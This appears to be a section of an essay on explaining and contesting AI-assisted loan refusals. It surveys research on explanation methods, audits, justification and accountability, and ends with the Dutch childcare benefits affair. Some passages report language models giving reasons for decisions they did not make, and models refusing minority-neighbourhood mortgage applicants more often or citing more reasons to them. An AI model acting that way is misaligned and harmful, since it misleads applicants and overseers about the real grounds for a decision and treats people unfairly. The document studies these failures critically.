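| Model maker | Training data, internal workings, the full chain of thought | Which loan files the bank enters and what its officers do with the output |
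| Application builder | Instructions, available tools, results of tests on loan files | The internals of a closed model, the bank's day-to-day use |
| Bank | The applicant's file, its own lending rules, what the officer did | How the model maker trained the model |
| Applicant | Whether the facts about her are right and complete | Most of the rest, unless somebody tells her |

For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people in ten private organisations, including developers, lawyers, product managers and end users. About half said they needed information on design decisions, and nearly as many wanted the reasons behind a model's outputs. People often could not get the information they needed. One team that assessed quality wanted to know who the end users were so that it could test for relevant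 biases, but had no access to them. Developers found it hard to describe systems that changed quickly, and companies withheld details to protect business secrets or to avoid helping attackers.

Several organisations that deployed AI systems did not know what harm the systems might cause, so they did not know what to ask their suppliers. One participant believed that making a system transparent necessarily made its outputs fair. The interviews are an early, informal survey of the researchers' contacts, and the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the interviews suggest that a bank should not wait for its supplier to volunteer information. Its contract could require the software firm to store every step the agent takes, report tests on pairs of applications, and give notice when the model maker changes the model, because old test results may not hold for a new version.

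### What the bank can honestly tell her

The bank can say more confidently what the agent did than why it did it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute treats a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a loan, this evidence includes a log of which documents the agent opened, which figures it copied from them, what it recommended and who acted on the recommendation. The software around the model should record these steps, so that the log does not depend on the model's own description.

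A log can show that the agent opened the applicant's bank statement, but not that the statement influenced the recommendation. The bank should therefore describe the documents as retrieved by the system, and call something a reason only if the bank has tested its effect on the recommendation or a person based the decision on it.

If a loan officer made the decision, the letter might read:

> An AI system helped with this decision. It retrieved your credit report and your latest bank statement and recommended that we refuse the loan. Ms Berg read both documents before seeing the recommendation. She refused the loan because your balance of $4,000 is below the $10,000 we require for a loan of this size. The system also wrote reasons for its recommendation, but we have not included them because we cannot confirm that they are the real ones.

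The applicant can check the figure and hold the bank to its $10,000 rule. The order of events also matters, because an officer who reads the recommendation first may pass on the model's reasons as her own. If the bank follows a different order, the letter has to change to match.

The last two sentences would be a problem for a bank that lets the model decide alone, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles the bank actually applied. A bank that cannot confirm the model's reasons would struggle to provide one. It could test many variations of her file and report which changes reversed the decision, but this would be slow and would miss anything the testers did not think to vary. It is safer to let the language model find the figures in her documents and leave the decision to a written rule or a readable scoring model, whose reasons the bank can confirm.

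## Can an organisation explain its system well and still escape accountability?

A bank that can confirm the reasons for its decision still chooses which ones to include in its letter, knowing that the applicant may use them against it. Researchers who design explanation methods mostly assume that the bank wants to help the applicant. Their methods may work less well if the bank would prefer that she not challenge the decision.

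### When the explainer and the reader are opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a diagnostic tool together with the doctors who will use it gains nothing from a misleading explanation. A bank that has refused a loan might. Applied to our case, their argument goes like this:

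1. The bank has to explain the refusal, but it is better off if the applicant cannot contest the refusal with what she learns.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a refusal. The score depends on all the inputs together, and every method of dividing it up rests on assumptions.
3. Many different explanations are therefore defensible. The method, its settings, the model and the people with whom the method compares the applicant all affect which one comes out.
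4. The bank makes these choices and the applicant sees only the result, so the bank can favour an explanation that suits it without writing anything false.
5. To check the explanation, an official would have to run the model on other cases. But an official who can do that learns more by testing the model directly and can ignore the explanation.

Experiments on public data support the third step. For a common type of model trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but the explanations could differ even when the models made the same prediction.

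An explanation can also change when the bank changes nothing. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP several times on the same models and people. SHAP usually relies on a random sample of other people's records, and a new sample can reorder the list of reasons. For one refused applicant, the top reasons changed from the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run to savings, the checking account and credit history in the second.

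How often the top reason changes between runs depends on the data. With one type of neural network, the usual top reason stayed in first place in about 96 percent of runs on the German data. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs gave different top reasons 43 percent of the time. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method repeatedly and reporting how much the results vary. One of their larger tests took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, a bank could easily run the method several times for a single letter, but the applicant can't see how many runs it made.

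An auditor cannot simply measure whether an explanation is faithful, because established measures can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a letter names the account balance as the reason for a refusal. One of the three measures tests whether the balance alone is enough for the model to refuse. Another tests how much the model's support for refusal drops without the balance. If a low balance and a short credit history are each enough for a refusal, the letter does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

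Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure of faithfulness tests a different claim about the model, and that the purpose of the explanation can help decide which claim matters. When they examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal notices, they found that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open. Unless someone settles those open choices in advance, the bank can make them itself.

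Bordt and colleagues are right about the bank's freedom to choose, but they go too far when they call explanations useless to anyone who can test the model. The applicant knows that she has $14,000 in her account, while an official who can run the model doesn't, and she may go to the official because of the letter. The bank's freedom is also limited because "With a balance of $14,000, you would have received the loan" is either true or false. Regulators could limit it further by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group before the bank refuses anyone. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, although they knew of no research that had tested such models between opposing parties.

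Even if the methods were fixed, the bank would still have to choose which few facts to include in an explanation. Barocas and colleagues observe that this choice gives the bank a new power, although the explanation is meant to return power to the applicant. Huang and Grote would let the applicant contest a refusal on the basis of any true counterfactual, including ones the bank left out. If the bank tells her that she would have received the loan with a higher balance, and she would also have received it at a different age, she should be able to contest the refusal on the basis of age.

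The bank could hardly list all such facts for her. Changing only her age or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would reverse the decision. Even if each protected characteristic has only one alternative value, there are seven combinations of changes to check for three characteristics and 31 for five. This strengthens Huang and Grote's case for letting applicants test some counterfactuals themselves.

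### Four objections that remain even if the explanation is honest

Now suppose the bank's letter is complete, clear and true. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford argue that people too readily assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they list is that information achieves little when nobody has the power to act on it. If the only lender in town tells an applicant that it marks down people who rent their homes, she knows more about the decision but still can't get a loan.

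Disclosure can fail even when everybody wants the same result. *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (boyd, 2016), a set of remarks for a European Parliament roundtable, describes the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, software that protected hundreds of thousands of web servers. The code was public and thousands of skilled programmers worked with it, but nobody noticed the flaw for more than two years.

The best reply is that one person can see a problem and another can fix it. Kyle Behm, the job-seeker in Vredenburgh's article, had no power over employers, but his father knew how to file a complaint. OpenSSL's public code probably also helped people eventually find the flaw. So a letter to a powerless applicant can still matter, provided she can take it to a body with power over the bank.

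Edwards and Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation seems to protect people but does little to protect them. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to investigate a lender. If the law relies on them to do it, the lender benefits whenever an applicant gives up. Institutions with staff and legal powers should do the investigating instead.

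This is a strong argument against relying on individuals alone, but institutions still need them, because an applicant may be the only person who can notice an error in her file. Individual complaints can also change the rules for others, as they did in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases.

A third objection, which Selbst and Barocas raise in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), is that an explanation can show what rule a model follows without showing whether the rule is justified. People usually judge that by intuition. A loan applicant who reads that a low balance counted against her can see why a lender would care. But if she reads that she lost points for applying at three in the morning, she can't tell whether this is a sound predictor, a coincidence in the data or a penalty for people who work nights.

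People cannot reliably judge such rules by intuition, because a rule that seems strange may reflect a real pattern, and even a plausible rule may be unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid part of the problem by holding the bank to its own standards, such as lending to people who will repay, but they deliberately do not question those standards. Selbst and Barocas want organisations to document why they built the model as they did, so that others can judge its purpose and design. Explaining the refusal still helps, because the applicant cannot ask the bank to justify the night-time rule until she knows it exists.

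The fourth objection is that the bank could prove it behaved properly without explaining its model to anybody. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll and colleagues, proposes using cryptography for this. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes a code computed from its model. If the bank later alters the model, the code no longer matches. After refusing an applicant, the bank supplies a mathematical proof that the original model produced the refusal from the applicant's figures. A regulator can check the proof without seeing the model, so the bank keeps its trade secret but cannot apply a different rule to some customers without being detected.

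Such a proof would show an applicant that the bank used the same model for her as for others, which no letter can do. But it would prove only consistency. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of correctness: whether a system follows its rules, and whether those are the right rules. A consistent model may still be unfair. The proof would also certify that the model had correctly processed a false balance of $4,000, and the applicant would have to see that figure to know it was wrong.

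### Would a justification be better?

Górski argues that credit applicants need justifications more than technical explanations. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reaches a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). People expect a judge to state the facts, cite the law and connect the two by argument, not to report her mood or which of her neurons fired. In Górski's view, technical explanations of AI are like a report on the judge's neurons, and a bank that gives them to customers complies with the law only formally.

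Górski compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish judge may follow an expert's opinion, and usually does, but cannot justify a ruling just by citing that opinion. Likewise, a bank that refuses credit should have to say more than that the score was low. It would set out the relevant facts about the applicant and the legal and contractual rules, and show how they lead to the refusal. Górski also cites European data protection guidance, which asks organisations to say what kinds of data they use, why the data are relevant and how they use them to reach a decision about the person.

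For the loan, the bank might write: "Our lending rules require savings of at least $10,000 for a loan of this size, because borrowers with less often miss payments after losing a job. Your balance is $4,000." This improves on a SHAP chart because the applicant can dispute the figure, the claim about borrowers or the reasonableness of the rule. The letter also commits the bank to a standard that it must apply to the next customer. Peters noted that software-generated reasons carry no such commitment.

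But the same letter could accompany a refusal that had nothing to do with savings. Suppose the model marked the applicant down for her postcode, and an employee then looked through the lending rules for one that she failed. Every sentence in the letter would still be true, and if she corrected her balance, the bank could find another rule. An applicant can contest a justification without knowing how the decision was made, but she usually needs to know that to expose a pretext.

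Górski's comparison with judges helps show when a justification is enough. A judge has to decide a case on the stated grounds, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if those grounds do not support it. If Ms Berg, the loan officer, considers the file herself and refuses the loan because of the savings rule, her justification describes the actual decision, but if the model decides and she only writes the justification afterwards, it may not give the actual reasons for the refusal.

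*Loomis*, a case Wisconsin's supreme court decided in 2016, involved COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending whose workings a company kept secret. According to Górski, the courts accepted this secrecy because the judge's decision had a separate rationale. The defendant could therefore dispute the judge's stated reasons but could not find out how the score had been calculated or how much it had influenced those reasons.

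Górski suggests that language models might write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation tools. A layer of logical rules would guard against false statements, though he admits that language models can invent facts. Veldanda's experiment raises a further doubt, because its models readily justified decisions they had not made. The proposal also depends on the technical explanations that Górski considers unsuitable for customers. He is right that customers shouldn't have to read them, but somebody has to, or the justification will have no connection to the model that made the decision.

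An auditor can test whether a stated rule is the real one. If the bank claims to refuse everyone with less than $10,000 in savings, the auditor can count how many people below that limit received similar loans. If many did, the rule does not explain the refusals. The applicant cannot run this test because she sees only her own case.

Huang and Grote use "justification" differently, to mean the defence of using a model at all, for everyone it affects. They point out that this puts the burden of proof on the bank, which has to show that its model is reliable and fair, whereas an applicant who contests her refusal has to detect the error. Górski's justification would be more valuable if it also shifted some of the burden to the bank in individual cases, by requiring it to show that its stated reason was the one it had acted on. The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually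 applied" already supports this. On a sound reading, the applicant is owed both a reason she can argue with and evidence that it is the real one.

### What has to stand behind the letter

An applicant who spots an error needs other people and institutions to find out what happened and correct the error. They can use what she knows.

| What stands behind the letter | What it makes possible | What the applicant can add |
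|---|---|---|
| Records | Reconstructing the refusal later | Which entry is false |
| A reviewable process | Finding the stage at which things went wrong | What she told the bank, and when |
| An independent audit | Detecting patterns across many people | Errors that form no pattern |
| Complaint and appeal | Changing the decision | The grounds for the challenge |
| A representative body | Bringing many cases with expert help | Her letter and her consent |

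Kroll starts with records, because nobody can be held accountable for conduct that left no trace. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself less than a minute after launch in 1996, at a direct cost of about $370 million. A software routine the rocket no longer needed had crashed because a number was too large for the space reserved for it. Investigators could reconstruct the failure and the earlier decision to leave the routine running. But programmers, designers, testers and managers had all had a chance to catch the problem, and no individual was held responsible.

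A loan refusal may involve as many people. To reconstruct it a year later, the bank needs the figures the model received, the model's version, the score, what the officer did and the letter. It also needs to know why it bought or built the system and how it tested it. Kroll explains that checks before launch are not enough because engineers normally write down a rule and verify that the product obeys it, but they cannot do this for a rule that a model learns from data. Somebody therefore has to be able to review the system's behaviour afterwards.

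In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) extend this idea to the whole decision process. They want organisations to keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning a system to dealing with the consequences of its decisions, because many failures happen outside the model. In the case of the missing digit, an explanation of the model would show that it worked properly, while a record of who entered the balance, and from which document, would show where the mistake was made.

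Audits can find patterns that no single applicant can see. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models on real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each model received every application twice, with the same finances but with the home in a different neighbourhood. One neighbourhood had many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other was mostly white with a similar relative income. The models had to approve or refuse each application and choose the reasons for any refusal from the nine standard codes that US lenders report.

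Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for one model's decisions on Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap, so an auditor who looked only at approvals would have passed it. But when it refused both versions of an application, it tended to give more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, leaving that applicant more to fix before reapplying. The difference in the number of reasons was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group.

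One of the nine codes is "Other", which gives an applicant nothing to contest. Instructions to avoid bias widened the gap in the use of this code across the models. Agarwal and colleagues also cite an analysis of human-era lending data from 2018 to 2021, which found that lenders gave "Other" as the reason more often to applicants of colour than to comparable white applicants.

The models were small, and the researchers gave them the minority share of each neighbourhood directly, so the results do not show how a commercial system would behave. Some of the differences in the number of reasons were also slight. One model's largest gap was between averages of 2.46 and 2.27. The study still shows that refusal letters can help auditors as well as inform recipients. If a bank keeps the letters, an auditor can compare the reasons that different groups receive.

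Audits miss isolated mistakes like the dropped digit. But if 15 applicants report the same kind of mistake in a month, the bank can look for a faulty form or a badly trained employee. It will notice the pattern only if the letters show applicants the figures and someone keeps track of the complaints.

A complaint can fail because the bank demands too much proof at the start. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the evidence that should overturn a decision. A serious possibility of error should be enough for a review. The applicant's bank statement easily meets this standard, and so might a true counterfactual about her age. A reviewer who can see the records should then decide whether to reverse the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation with the bank rather than in court, so the bank's procedure matters more to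 most people than their right to sue.

### Acting for many people

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that a system's aggregate effects may be wrong even if each decision could survive an appeal. For example, a model may refuse slightly more loans in poor districts and help to keep them poor, even if there is a defensible reason for each refusal. He also describes how Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but the automation and loss of skills it had brought to social work remained. An individual claimant's appeal could not have reversed those changes.

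Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that citizens rarely use official disclosures themselves, because there are too many and they are too complicated. Organisations have to read them, interpret them and take up the matter. *Transparent to whom*, an article on algorithms in public and private organisations, agrees and goes further, concluding that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. A consumer association can be such an audience for a bank. Under the GDPR, people can also authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf.

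Bordt and colleagues mention that individuals could pool the decisions and explanations they receive, giving them a limited form of an examiner's access to the model. If 500 refused applicants sent their decision letters to a consumer association, it could check whether people with similar finances got different reasons, or whether the bank had enforced its savings rule against only some of them. The sample would be skewed, because satisfied customers would not write in. The letters could not prove discrimination, but they could give a regulator good grounds to demand the bank's records.

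Bogiatzis-Gibbons would go further and let the public decide whether a system should exist at all. For government systems he proposes an independent supervisory power, separate from the executive, and for AI more broadly he suggests citizens' assemblies. One objection is that citizens lack the knowledge to do this well. He replies that assemblies can hear experts, provided they hear competing ones. His approach seems more suitable for welfare or policing systems than for one bank's scoring model, but it addresses whether a model should judge people in the first place, which explanations of individual decisions leave out.

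### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. It often reclaimed a whole year's benefits because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and drove many families deep into debt. A risk-scoring model helped select the applications that officials examined, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Górski cites the affair as an example of opaque tools contributing to discrimination. Officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and had no further insight into them.

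The exchange between actor and forum failed at every stage. The officials who should have explained the selection could not, because they did not know what produced a high score. Parents who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages, so they could not question the case against them. When parents went to court, the judges often agreed with the authority. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted that parents could lose the entire benefit over a small mistake, so the families bore the consequences while the authority carried on.

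Better explanations would have helped with only some of this. A parent who learned that a signature was missing could have supplied it, and one who learned that her nationality had raised her score would have had strong evidence of discrimination. But a parent could understand her case perfectly, prove that her mistake was minor, and still lose everything under the rule that the courts upheld. Officials' zeal in pursuing fraud and the harsh repayment rule probably did more damage than the model's scores, and an explanation of the scores would have revealed neither.

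The affair lasted so long mainly because the forums meant to hold the authority to account failed to do so. The courts could have stopped the authority but for years did not. Pressure came instead from journalists, a few members of parliament and a lawyer who represented many of the parents. They could compare cases and show that the families' troubles were not just individual bad luck. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the government, the tax authority, parliament itself and the courts. The government resigned the following month.
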